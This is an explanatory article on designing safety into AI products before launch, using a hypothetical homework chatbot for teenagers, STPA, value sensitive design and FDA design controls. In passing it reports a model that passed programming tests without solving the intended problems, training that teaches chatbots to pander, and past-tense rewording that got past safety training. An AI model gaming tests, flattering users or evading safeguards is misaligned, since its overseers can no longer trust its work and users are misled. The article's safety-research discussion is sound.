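# Designing safety into AI products before launch: identifying the people affected and testing before release

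## What it means to design safety in before launch

Safety by design means working out, before a product is released, whom it could harm and how, then building and testing it to prevent that harm. Makers of physical goods have long done this, and the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) guide *Safety by Design* gives the seatbelt in every car as the standard example. Online platforms adopted the practice later. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act now require them to assess such risks routinely, according to TSPA's chapter *SbD*, and regulators and researchers have since urged companies that build AI products to do the same.

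In a hypothetical example, a small company builds a homework chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17. The chatbot explains school subjects, comments on drafts and sets practice questions. It also remembers earlier conversations, so a pupil who struggled with fractions in October doesn't have to say so again in November. The company rents a general-purpose AI model from a large developer and adds instructions, a memory and an app. Schools pay for the chatbot, and pupils use it on their own phones at any hour, mostly with no adult nearby. The company plans to launch it for every pupil at every subscribing school on the first day of the autumn term.

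### The terms

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a product or be affected by it. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the product, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but still feel its effects. Here, the pupils are direct stakeholders. If a pupil describes a classmate's family troubles to a chatbot that remembers them, the classmate is an indirect stakeholder. Designers can usually list the direct stakeholders easily. Because a product can affect many other people slightly, it is harder, as Friedman and her co-authors point out, to identify the indirect stakeholders who have a lot to gain or lose. One team they cite was designing a phone app for bus passengers and found that bus drivers were among these stakeholders.

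Harm means actual injury or loss to a person, group or institution. There is no agreed catalogue of harms, but TSPA offers Microsoft's as a starting point. It includes injury, lost opportunities, violated rights and the erosion of democratic institutions.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic gas. The release is a hazard, but whether it harms anyone depends on the wind. Engineers can't control the wind, so they focus on preventing the release. For the chatbot, a secret stored in memory where a brother could read it is a hazard, even when he doesn't look.

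Other writers use "hazard" more loosely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count any event or activity with the potential to cause harm as a hazard in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes "AI hazards", meaning potential dangers, from "AI incidents", meaning actual harms. The engineers' sense is more useful to a designer because it picks out something the designer can change.

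A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the product must do or must never do. Leveson and Thomas derive requirements by inverting hazards, so "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a rule that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. They add a second kind of rule for when the hazard occurs anyway, in this case a requirement to detect the violation and prevent a collision. They also avoid the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard because it doesn't specify the dangerous condition. A rule that the homework chatbot "must not give unsafe advice" would have the same defect, so a tester couldn't check it.

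Verification means checking that the product meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it serves its real users safely in real conditions, and therefore that the requirements were the right ones. Suppose the company requires the chatbot to show a helpline number whenever a pupil mentions self-harm. Testers send it two thousand such messages and the number appears every time, so the chatbot passes verification. But if distressed pupils take the number as a sign that the conversation is over and close the app without calling anyone, the chatbot fails validation. Sending more test messages would not have exposed this problem, because they only test whether the number appears.

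### From first interviews to monitoring

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, take their order of work from classic safety engineering: specify the properties the system should have, validate that those properties are desirable, design and build the system, then verify that it meets the specification. Control and monitoring follow once the system is in use. Validation therefore starts on paper, before anything is built, but can only finish with real users. In safety by design, work to understand the people affected comes before all of this, making a sequence of seven steps.

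The maker first finds out whom the product affects. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking them what they value, and translating each value into a loss to avoid. Friedman and colleagues want the designers to write down both why they included each group and why they left others out.

The next step is to learn about those people's circumstances and limits. A 13-year-old may read slowly, may be using the chatbot at one in the morning, and may not know that a fluent answer can be wrong. TSPA recommends consulting users directly, with particular attention to children, people with disabilities, and linguistic and cultural minorities. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan said at a workshop documented in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that involving community members early significantly raises the chance of anticipating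 harms and dealing with them before anyone develops the technology. This is an observation from her own practice, not a measured effect, but it is plausible because a complaint about the memory feature takes little work to act on while the feature is still being designed.

The maker then writes the requirements, and can take some from existing standards. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, cover filtering, monitoring, and design and testing, as well as emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. A company that had thought of its chatbot only as a maths tutor would find risks there that it had not considered.

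The next step is design, where many of the choices that matter for safety look like ordinary product choices, such as whether the memory is on by default and whether a pupil can see and erase what it holds.

Gabriella Waters of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described to the National Academies workshop three ways to test a system against its requirements. Model testing compares the system's outputs with known or expected ones. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, for instance by posing as a pupil who wants the chatbot to write a whole essay or to keep a dangerous secret. In field testing, large numbers of people use the application in realistic settings. Model testing and red teaming mostly serve verification. Field testing comes closest to validation but is the slowest and most expensive of the three.

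Someone then decides whether to release the product, hold it back or stage the release, which means giving it to a small or selected group first and widening access as evidence comes in. The homework chatbot could spend a term in two schools before the others get it. Casper and Mindermann call for staged release, modelled on clinical trials, for products that might affect mental health. Who decides varies a good deal between companies. In TSPA's account of how safety work matures, companies at the middle stage include safety staff in product reviews without necessarily giving them a veto, and only the most mature make a formal risk review a condition of launch.

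The last step is post-release monitoring, measuring behaviour and harm after launch in order to correct or withdraw the product. It is part of the approach from the start. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2024), lists "constant monitoring for unanticipated harms" alongside assessing harms and engineering out misuse, so even the approach's official advocates expect to miss some harms before launch.

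### The habit it is meant to replace

A common alternative is to launch, wait for complaints and add a filter for each one. For example, a parent might report that a homework chatbot wrote a starvation diet for a 14-year-old. The company blocks the word "diet", but pupils soon get around the block by using another word. TSPA describes reviewing content after people have created it as the main solution among technology companies. The World Economic Forum's *Safety by Design (SbD)* contrasts safety by design with retrofitting safeguards after something has gone wrong, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University makes the same contrast for AI systems in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

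eSafety's *New tools for tech companies to prioritise safety* tells start-ups that an hour spent understanding online harms could save them months or years of lost revenue and trust, but this is a regulator's encouragement, not an estimate. Casper and Mindermann give firmer support, judging that the established methods of prompting, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), red teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. A company can apply the first three before launch, but monitoring mostly comes after it, so their judgement supports careful practice in general somewhat more than it supports doing everything in advance. TSPA says the goal is not to prevent every harm, and it includes redress for people the product has already hurt. Designing safety in differs from adding it after launch mainly in how much the maker knows when the first user arrives.

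### Why AI products strain the sequence

The sequence suits a product with a fixed function, such as a seatbelt. A chatbot fits it badly, for several reasons.

Pupils can type anything into it. Bengio and colleagues call settings like this "open-ended domains", where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Small changes in wording can matter. Researchers they cite got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

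A chatbot's outputs also vary, because a language model generally chooses each next word partly by chance. The same question can get a sound answer one day and a poor one the next, so a passed test is only a sample of the chatbot's behaviour. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

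The homework chatbot also runs on a general-purpose model, which can write love letters, discuss medication and play the part of a friend. The company gets those abilities whether it wants them or not. The model's developer will have tested it, but without this company's instructions, memory feature or teenage users. To address this gap, Boulbaba Ben Amor of Inception, a G42 company, used the ITU report to urge policymakers to evaluate full AI products and not only the core models inside them.

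Requirements are also harder to build into a model than into ordinary software, where a programmer can write them as rules. Much of a model's behaviour comes from training, which rewards whatever the developer managed to measure. Casper and Mindermann describe a system that found ways to pass the tests on its programming work without solving the intended problems. They also warn that training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. If the homework chatbot learned from pupils' thumbs-up, it might well learn to give them the answers.

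Finally, the product keeps changing, because the company will adjust its instructions every few weeks and the developer will replace the underlying model. Either change, even one that looks cosmetic, can invalidate earlier test results. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which language models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. A company might make the same kind of change to a product for teenagers without testing it again. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known real case of an update going wrong.

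### Three positions

These difficulties have produced three views of what a maker owes the public before launch.

The first view is that a maker should find out early who the product could harm, turn those findings into requirements, and release the product only after it passes tests against them. Supporters accept that some harms will be missed, but think a maker has no excuse for missing those that a few weeks of interviews and testing would have revealed.

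Advocates of limited release reply that some harms appear only when people use a product in their own lives, even after thorough preparation. They would release the product to a small group sooner, watch closely, and widen access as the evidence allows.

Others object that interviews, tests and trial groups all leave the decision with the company that wants to launch. They argue that people a product could harm should be able to stop the project, because a company can listen to advice and then ignore it.

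The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Can anyone name the harms before the product exists? The company could probably guess that pupils will use the chatbot to cheat. Whether it could guess that some will come to prefer it to their friends is less clear.
- How much does a clean test result rule out? Two thousand good answers are reassuring, but a popular chatbot could give that many in a morning.
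- Do tests of a chatbot predict how it behaves in use, with a real pupil, months into a conversation that it remembers?
- Who may hold back a release: the product team, a safety officer, a regulator, or the pupils and parents themselves?

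## The case for starting with the people affected

The people affected by a product can help identify harms early because they know things its makers may not. A company building a homework chatbot probably doesn't know that one 13-year-old does her homework on her mother's phone, or that the counsellor at her school works only on Tuesdays. The girl and her teachers know both facts and would mention them if asked. Advocates add that the answers are most useful before the design is settled, since each later decision builds on earlier ones. Academic designers, an association of engineers and a child-protection organisation have all built methods on this reasoning.

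### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value sensitive design at the University of Washington around 1990. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy or fair treatment. A design can help or hinder these values even if the designer hasn't thought about them, so Friedman and Kahn want designers to consider them deliberately. A team carries out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, moving back and forth between them as the design changes.

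In a conceptual investigation, which happens mostly at a desk, the team works out who the stakeholders are, what they value and where those values conflict. Parents may want to read their children's conversations with the homework chatbot, while a 15-year-old may want to keep them private. If the team misses this conflict, a programmer will settle it by choosing a default setting for the parent account.

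In an empirical investigation, the team interviews, surveys or observes the people affected. It might learn that most pupils don't mind a parent seeing which subjects they worked on, but would stop using the chatbot if the parent could read what they wrote.

A technical investigation studies the technology, either by examining how people use existing products or by designing something that supports the values the team has identified. Here the engineers might discover that the memory stores whole sentences, so showing parents only the subjects would require a second record. The team would then have to consult the pupils again, who may dislike a second record just as much.

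One of Friedman's methods, value dams and flows, helps a team choose between designs. The team first drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favours the remaining options that appeal to many people. For example, most pupils might enjoy a public leaderboard of study hours, but the team would drop it if a few pupils with dyslexia said it would humiliate them. The method gives small groups real influence, but only while the company chooses to use it.

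Critics have challenged the idea of a value itself. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected that a ready-made list of values can keep designers from noticing what matters in a particular place. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that the definition of a value is vague and risks confusing what people prefer with what is morally important. Her objection is serious for the homework chatbot, because plenty of pupils would prefer one that writes the whole essay. Interviews can establish that pupils want this, but not whether the company should provide it. In their 2019 book, Friedman and David Hendry commit the approach to human well-being, justice and dignity, which at least gives a designer grounds for refusing. For AI, Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel further proposed that makers monitor a system throughout its life and redesign it when unwanted values appear, because a learning system can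 have effects that nobody foresaw.

### IEEE 7000 and Thorn's guidelines

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, turned similar ideas into a standard, IEEE 7000, in 2021. An organisation that follows it asks selected stakeholders about their ethical values, ranks those values, and records which part of the design serves each one. According to iTeh's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), an international edition appeared in November 2022, and the standard applies to organisations of every size and type.

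The trail is the standard's main practical advantage over a folder of interview notes. The chatbot company's records would link "privacy" to a rule that the memory must not keep a classmate's family troubles, and link that rule to the filter that enforces it. An engineer who wanted to remove the filter a year later could see who had asked for it and why. But the organisation selects the stakeholders, and a complete trail doesn't show whether it selected the right people.

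Thorn, which works to prevent child sexual abuse, developed *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. The paper applies safety by design to AI models that produce text and images. It opens with the claim that the people who built the internet considered attacks on computers from early on, but that a broad debate about harm to children started only in the 1990s, and platforms have struggled to catch up ever since. This gives the early internet too much credit for security, since its email system had no way to check who had sent a message, but the point about children doesn't depend on it.

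Thorn has a more persuasive argument about training data. An image model trained on both adult sexual material and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two to produce abuse images unlike anything in its data. A developer can remove or separate the material before training. The developer can also add filters after training, but anyone with their own copy of the model can remove them, and Thorn reports that offenders mainly use models that already circulate freely. The children in the photographs are indirect stakeholders, and most don't know the model exists. Developers can't interview these children, so they have to learn about the danger from people who work with victims.

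Thorn reports that eleven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have publicly committed to the principles. The pledges show that large developers accept the argument, but they are not evidence of how much abuse material the principles have prevented. Thorn has since written a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute that builds on the principles, and it expects such technical standards to make outside audits possible. Although Thorn specialises in finding overlooked victims, it acknowledges that its guidelines lean towards the perspective of richer countries, so they probably leave out some of the people affected.

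### Drawing the stakeholder map

A stakeholder map is an annotated list that a small team can draft in an afternoon. It starts with roles: pupil, parent, class teacher, head teacher, technician. Broad roles need splitting. "Pupil" covers both a 13-year-old who reads slowly and a 17-year-old applying to university, and the chatbot could harm them in quite different ways.

The next group is people who don't use the product but are affected by it. The team can find many of them by going through everything the product takes in, stores or sends out, and asking whom it concerns. The product's memory, for example, holds stories about classmates and siblings. Its essay feedback affects the teacher who later marks the essay and the pupil who wrote hers without help. A language model can suggest more people who might be affected, but someone still has to check whether the suggestions make sense.

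The team then adds people who might misuse the product. One pupil might want a cruel poem about another. A stranger who got hold of a child's login could use the memory to learn where she goes after school. For each person, the team writes down what that person would want and which feature would provide it.

The team also notes who has the least power to complain. A head teacher can cancel the contract, a parent can send an email, and a pupil can press the thumbs-down button. A classmate mentioned in someone else's conversation can't complain, because she doesn't know the conversation took place. A company that launches first and waits for complaints will therefore hear most from the people best able to look after themselves.

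Finally, the team recruits people from each group. Schools asked for volunteers tend to send their keenest pupils, so the team must also ask specifically for pupils who are still learning English, have few friends, or refuse to use chatbots. It needs parents' consent and someone trained to act if a child reveals abuse. The team can't realistically advertise for bullies, but pupils who have been bullied and staff who deal with bullying know a lot about how bullies behave.

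Some evidence suggests that reading a design from different people's perspectives catches more mistakes. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that reviewers who each took an assigned perspective found about 35% more defects than reviewers without one, with gains of 15% to 50% across studies. Those reviewers were looking for faults in software and its documents, not for harm to people. Still, it takes very little effort to have one colleague read the draft requirements as the classmate and another as the bully.

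### What interviews, visits and diaries reveal

Interviews are good for finding out what people want, what they fear and what has already happened to them. In value sensitive design, the interviewer typically asks whether a feature is all right, and then why. Two pupils might both object to a chatbot's memory feature, one because her mother would read what it stores and the other because a chatbot once remembered something false about her. The interviewer then learns that the first pupil needs a way to lock the memory and the second a way to edit it. But people describe their own habits unreliably, and a 14-year-old may not tell an adult stranger what she types to a chatbot late at night.

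Researchers who watch people use a product in its usual setting can notice things that people don't mention because they seem too ordinary. At a homework club, a researcher might see pupils photograph the worksheet instead of typing the question, three friends share one phone and therefore the AI's memory, or a boy copy down the answer while the explanation is still appearing. But pupils behave better when someone is watching, and researchers can't observe a teenager using the product in their bedroom at one in the morning.

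A diary study covers some of those hours. Participants use a prototype, or a similar product, and write a short entry each evening for several weeks, which makes this the best of these methods for seeing change. A pupil's entries might be about fractions in the first week and about a quarrel with her best friend in the third. Diaries include only what people choose to write down, and the pupils who keep going for a month are probably more conscientious than the rest.

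### From a worry to a requirement

The table gives six entries from a possible map for the homework chatbot, with a requirement for each.

| Stakeholder | What they could lose | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil who is behind in maths | Practice at working things out | On a practice question, the chatbot must give a hint and wait for an attempt before it shows the solution. |
| Pupil in distress at night | The chance of help from an adult | When a pupil mentions self-harm, the chatbot must show a helpline number and, in the same reply, offer to help write a message to an adult the pupil trusts. |
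| Pupil who talks to the chatbot every evening | Sleep and time with friends | When a pupil says goodbye, the chatbot must reply without asking a question or raising a new topic. |
| Classmate whom a pupil talks about | Privacy | The memory must not keep health, family or sexual information about anyone except the pupil. |
| Target of a bully who uses the chatbot | Reputation and safety at school | The chatbot must refuse to write insulting or sexual text about a named pupil, including as a story or a joke. |
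| Teacher | A true picture of what each pupil can do | The chatbot must not write more than two consecutive sentences of work that a pupil says is for marking. |

The classmate, the bully's target and the teacher don't use the chatbot, so a company that studied only its users could easily have missed all of them. The second requirement also addresses a problem from the earlier example, in which pupils took the helpline number to mean the conversation was over. Testing with real pupils would show whether the offer of a message solves it.

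The rule about saying goodbye took the most work. Suppose it began with a mother telling an interviewer, "I'm worried it'll become her best friend." A tester can't check for that directly, so the interviewer asks what the mother would notice if it came true. She says her daughter would still be chatting past midnight.

The designers then look for something in the chatbot that would contribute to this. They try a prototype and find that when a pupil says goodnight, it often replies with a cheerful question about tomorrow. This is a hazard in the engineers' sense. They write the rule, and then a test for it: 500 goodbyes in different wordings, including misspelt and half-finished ones, with no more than two replies that contain a question or a new topic. The figure of two is a judgement, and writing it down lets other people argue with it. (Makers of medical devices follow stricter versions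 of these steps, with formal hazard analysis and user testing.)

Lastly, the interviewer reads the rule back to the mother. She'll probably say that it helps but doesn't cover everything, since her daughter could still come to prefer the chatbot to her friends even without any late-night questions. The company can't test for that before launch, but it can record it as something to measure afterwards, which is better than treating the worry as settled.

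### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Researchers at Google studied what happened when an accurate AI system reached the people it was meant for. The system checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was expected to give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

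Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the use of a deep learning system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited regularly over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients (Emma Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020). A parallel study measured the system's performance on patients who had agreed to take part.

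Google's engineers had designed the system to reject low-quality photographs because blur or shadow can hide signs of disease. The nurses worked fast, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected were told they would have to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which for some meant losing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some retook it. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) notes that the retakes lengthened visits for staff who already had too many patients. The system also had to upload each image, which was slow at several clinics with poor internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

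Testing accuracy in the laboratory could not have revealed any of this, because a score on good photographs doesn't measure how often a busy nurse can take one or how a rejection affects the patient. The approval rules in the US and Europe at the time also focused mainly on accuracy, so no regulator would have required Google to investigate these questions.

During the study, the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside patients' medical records before anyone decided on a referral, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image, and the two were about equally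 good at recognising patients without sight-threatening disease. The programme still referred 31.5% of patients, some because their images were unreadable. By March 2026, partners in India, Thailand and Australia had used the model for over one million screenings, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026).

This is good evidence for visiting the place of use, but weaker evidence for doing so before building anything. Beede's team arrived with a finished system and tried it on real patients, so advocates of limited release can also cite the study. *AI in the "Real World"* argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. This seems right for the lighting and the internet connections, because nurses were photographing eyes in those clinics before Google came. Google could probably have predicted the rejections by making a short visit and running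 a few hundred ordinary clinic photographs through the model. The nurses' irritation at being overruled would have been harder to discover without a working system. No one compared these clinics with others that had no field researchers, so it is unknown how much the fieldwork contributed to the later success.

### Whether early fixes are cheaper

Supporters of early work often add that it saves money. They usually cite Barry Boehm, a software engineer who published a curve in the 1970s and 1980s showing how the cost of fixing an error grows as a project advances. His data came from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. For the larger projects, an error in the requirements cost roughly 100 times as much to fix by the time the software was ready for delivery. The cost grows because one wrong sentence in a specification can turn into hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests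 and many pages of manual that someone has to correct.

Boehm later softened the claim. He and Basili wrote in 2001 that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture reduces the ratio even for large systems, because it confines most fixes to small parts of the program.

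Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested whether errors take longer to fix later in a project, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed, so the researchers could compare the time needed to fix similar errors early and late.

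They found no consistent increase in the time needed to fix errors caught later. Errors in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix when developers caught them while reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes in tests of individual components, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Times varied so much within each stage that these differences were not statistically significant. A later stage stood out in only one comparison, where the median fix took three times as long, far less than 100 times.

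Menzies and colleagues also traced citations for the older claim, and nearly all led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One table listed nine sources for the rising cost of errors, but only one used real project data, and four were fictitious examples. Other evidence for the effect includes reports from Toshiba and IBM of ratios above 100 on large projects, but the underlying data aren't available to check.

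The new study also has limits. Every project used the same disciplined development method, in which programmers review their own work and each other's at every stage, and the teams removed 44% of defects before they began coding. That careful early work may be why late fixes took little effort. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and about two months. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so their own study should have found them too. That is a fair argument against treating Boehm's curve as a general law, but the study didn't measure how much effort fixes take after launch.

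The homework chatbot resembles the projects in this study more than it resembles a 1970s mainframe system. Changing its written instructions takes minutes at any stage, but changing what its memory stores is harder once thousands of pupils have records in it, and undoing a bad choice of training data can mean training a model again. The effort needed for a late fix depends heavily on which decision was wrong, so a company can't justify every early interview by promising that it will save more work than it takes.

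These figures all measure developers' time and money, but a harmful product mostly hurts other people. Suppose a fault in the memory exposes a pupil's secret in one of every 10,000 conversations, and pupils hold 50,000 conversations a day. If a fix takes two weeks to arrive, the fault will have exposed 70 secrets that can't be made private again, even if the repair took an engineer only 20 minutes. This argument holds whatever the shape of Boehm's curve, and it is strongest where the harm is hard to reverse and the people who suffer it are unlikely to complain.

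Interviews may not supply all the requirements in advance. Boehm and Basili wanted teams to get things right early, but they accepted that many requirements for interactive software emerge only when people try a prototype. The mother in the example could describe her worry before the chatbot existed, but the designers found the cheerful question at bedtime only by using a prototype.

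## What medicine, aviation and other high-stakes fields add

Interviewing people about their fears won't uncover every way a machine might go wrong. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have methods for working through the possible failures on paper, then linking each danger to a rule and a test. Advocates of designing safety into AI products borrow heavily from these methods.

### STPA, step by step

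Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for systems that depend on software. Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that could break, but Leveson argued that many accidents happen while every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the pedals in the real aircraft didn't. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. The pedals weren't faulty, so the best remedy was to correct the software.

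STPA treats safety as a control problem. A person or a machine gives commands and receives information about their effects, and either the commands or the information can be faulty. The homework chatbot's designers could apply the analysis's four steps to the case of a pupil who types at one in the morning that she wants to hurt herself.

They begin with losses and hazards. The list can include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but a loss shouldn't name a cause such as "human error". The two losses that matter most here are that a pupil is injured or dies, and that a pupil's secret reaches someone who uses it against her. The handbook suggests keeping to about seven to ten hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause. One hazard might be "A pupil has told the chatbot that she may hurt herself, and nobody able to help her knows."

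Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that if a pupil tells the chatbot this, someone able to help must find out. Constraints at this stage leave the solution open, so the chatbot could give a helpline number and offer to help the pupil write to a trusted adult, or it could alert the school counsellor. The constraint conflicts with the pupil's privacy if the adult who finds out is the person she is afraid of, and the team can see this conflict before anyone writes code.

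The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. The company, at the top, instructs the chatbot. The chatbot responds to the pupil and sends alerts to the counsellor, who can contact the pupil. A downward arrow doesn't guarantee compliance, since the chatbot can show the pupil a number but can't make them ring it. Just drawing the diagram can expose gaps. In this one, the chatbot gets no feedback on whether the pupil rang, and the company gets none on whether the counsellor opened the alert.

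The team then looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. An automatic brake command is useful when an aircraft lands and dangerous when it takes off. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and they describe the list as provably complete. Applied to the chatbot's help message, it might produce these entries:

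- The chatbot doesn't show the message when a pupil needs it, because she wrote "I'm done with everything" and never mentioned self-harm.
- The chatbot shows the message when doing so causes harm. A pupil writing about *Romeo and Juliet* sees it four times in an evening and learns to scroll past it.
- The message comes too late or in the wrong order, after a long explanation of the fractions she asked about in the same breath.
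- The chatbot stops too soon or continues too long. It returns to fractions at her next reply, or repeats the number for a week until she no longer confides in it.

A team writing requirements from memory would probably think of the missing message but overlook the *Romeo and Juliet* problem. The handbook also tells analysts to record an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists, because it may fail. The company couldn't leave out the missing message just because the model's developer had already trained the model to respond to distress.

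Lastly, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. Often the controller acts on a wrong "process model", its picture of the situation. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration sets off the touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. Similarly, the chatbot could mistake the pupil's message for fiction if its memory contained a note that she writes horror stories. The developer's own tests would not have revealed this because they were run without the memory feature.

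Other scenarios start with a correct command that has no effect. Suppose the chatbot alerts the counsellor at 1 a.m. on a Wednesday. She works only on Tuesdays, so she reads the alert six days later. The chatbot, the alert system and the counsellor have all followed the design. The team could require alerts to go to someone on duty, and to pass to another person if nobody opens them within ten minutes. It could also forbid the chatbot from telling a pupil that an adult knows until one has opened the alert. An interview would have revealed which days the counsellor works, but someone would still have had to see how her schedule affected the alert.

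In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about keeping a powerful AI system under control. The analysis found causes of failure that a less structured one may miss. Mylius also observed that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. The example is a good reason to try STPA on AI, but it doesn't show how many accidents STPA would prevent. STPA considers worst cases and gives no probabilities, so a team with forty scenarios and time to fix ten must use its own judgement to choose which ones.

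The method also takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, not doubt about the method's value, as the main limit on its use, and presents a tool that has language models do part of the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that models help engineers find unsafe control actions and write loss scenarios. Such a tool can itself cause accidents, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also applies STPA to its own tool. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A language model could quickly give the chatbot company fifty plausible scenarios, but it wouldn't know about the counsellor's Tuesdays unless someone told it.

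### From a hazard to a test result

Medical device makers in the United States must keep a record that connects their requirements to their tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 and judged that adequate control of design might have prevented 44% of them. The FDA made this estimate in hindsight and later wrote the rules itself, but the estimate helps explain why regulators stopped relying on inspections of finished goods. Congress authorised "design controls" in 1990, and they took effect in 1997.

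The FDA's current quality regulation for medical devices, described in its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), has applied since 2 February 2026 and adopts the international standard ISO 13485. The old regulation required risk management only during design, but the new one requires it throughout the product's life, according to Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024). Under eCFR's *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system*, the design rules cover all devices in the two higher risk classes and low-risk devices that run on software. The maker of a homework chatbot doesn't have to follow these design rules, but it can copy them.

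In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, FDA official Tartal teaches the process with an imaginary portable device. The firm first writes its target weight as "3 lb ± 1 kg", then notices the mixed units and corrects them to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The device weighs 3.2 lb, which meets the requirement. A review team then realises that the device will be used by lifeguards and Coast Guard crews, who already carry a lot of equipment. The firm adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag, and checks this with real bags. Finally, Coast Guard personnel at several locations carry production units and report that they barely notice the weight.

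Tartal summarizes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". His device passed its weight check before anyone asked who would carry it. The rules require makers to finish validation before release, using units that represent the final product.

He recommends starting this process when research is ending and the firm has shown that its idea can work. That is later than advocates of safety by design would like, because by then the firm has settled on a product. The US defence department's *RAI Toolkit* is closer to their view. Under the toolkit, teams identify stakeholders and describe the use before deciding whether to proceed, and then set requirements.

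Traceability means that anyone can follow a hazard to its requirement, test and result, and back. The table shows these links for one of the chatbot's hazards, with invented results.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil has told the chatbot that she may hurt herself, and nobody able to help her knows. | The chatbot must show a helpline number and, in the same reply, offer to help write a message to an adult the pupil trusts. | Verification: 1,000 messages in varied wording, including slang and misspellings | Failed on 3 messages, all containing "lol". The company changed the instructions, and all 1,000 passed. |
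| The same | The same | Validation: 15 pupils aged 13 and 14 act out the situation on their own phones | 6 pupils accepted the offer, assumed the message had already gone and closed the app. The company must redesign the button and test again. |

After the redesign, the button might read "Write it now, then press send". A year later, a designer who finds this wording clumsy can look up the record of the six pupils before shortening it. IEEE 7000 calls for a similar record linking values to features, and the medical rules extend that record to the test results.

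### Human factors validation

The test with 15 pupils is a small version of human factors validation, which looks for use errors. A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result the maker did not intend. The main US guidance is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency first issued the guidance in 2016 and revised it in August 2026, largely to update its definitions, without changing its core expectations.

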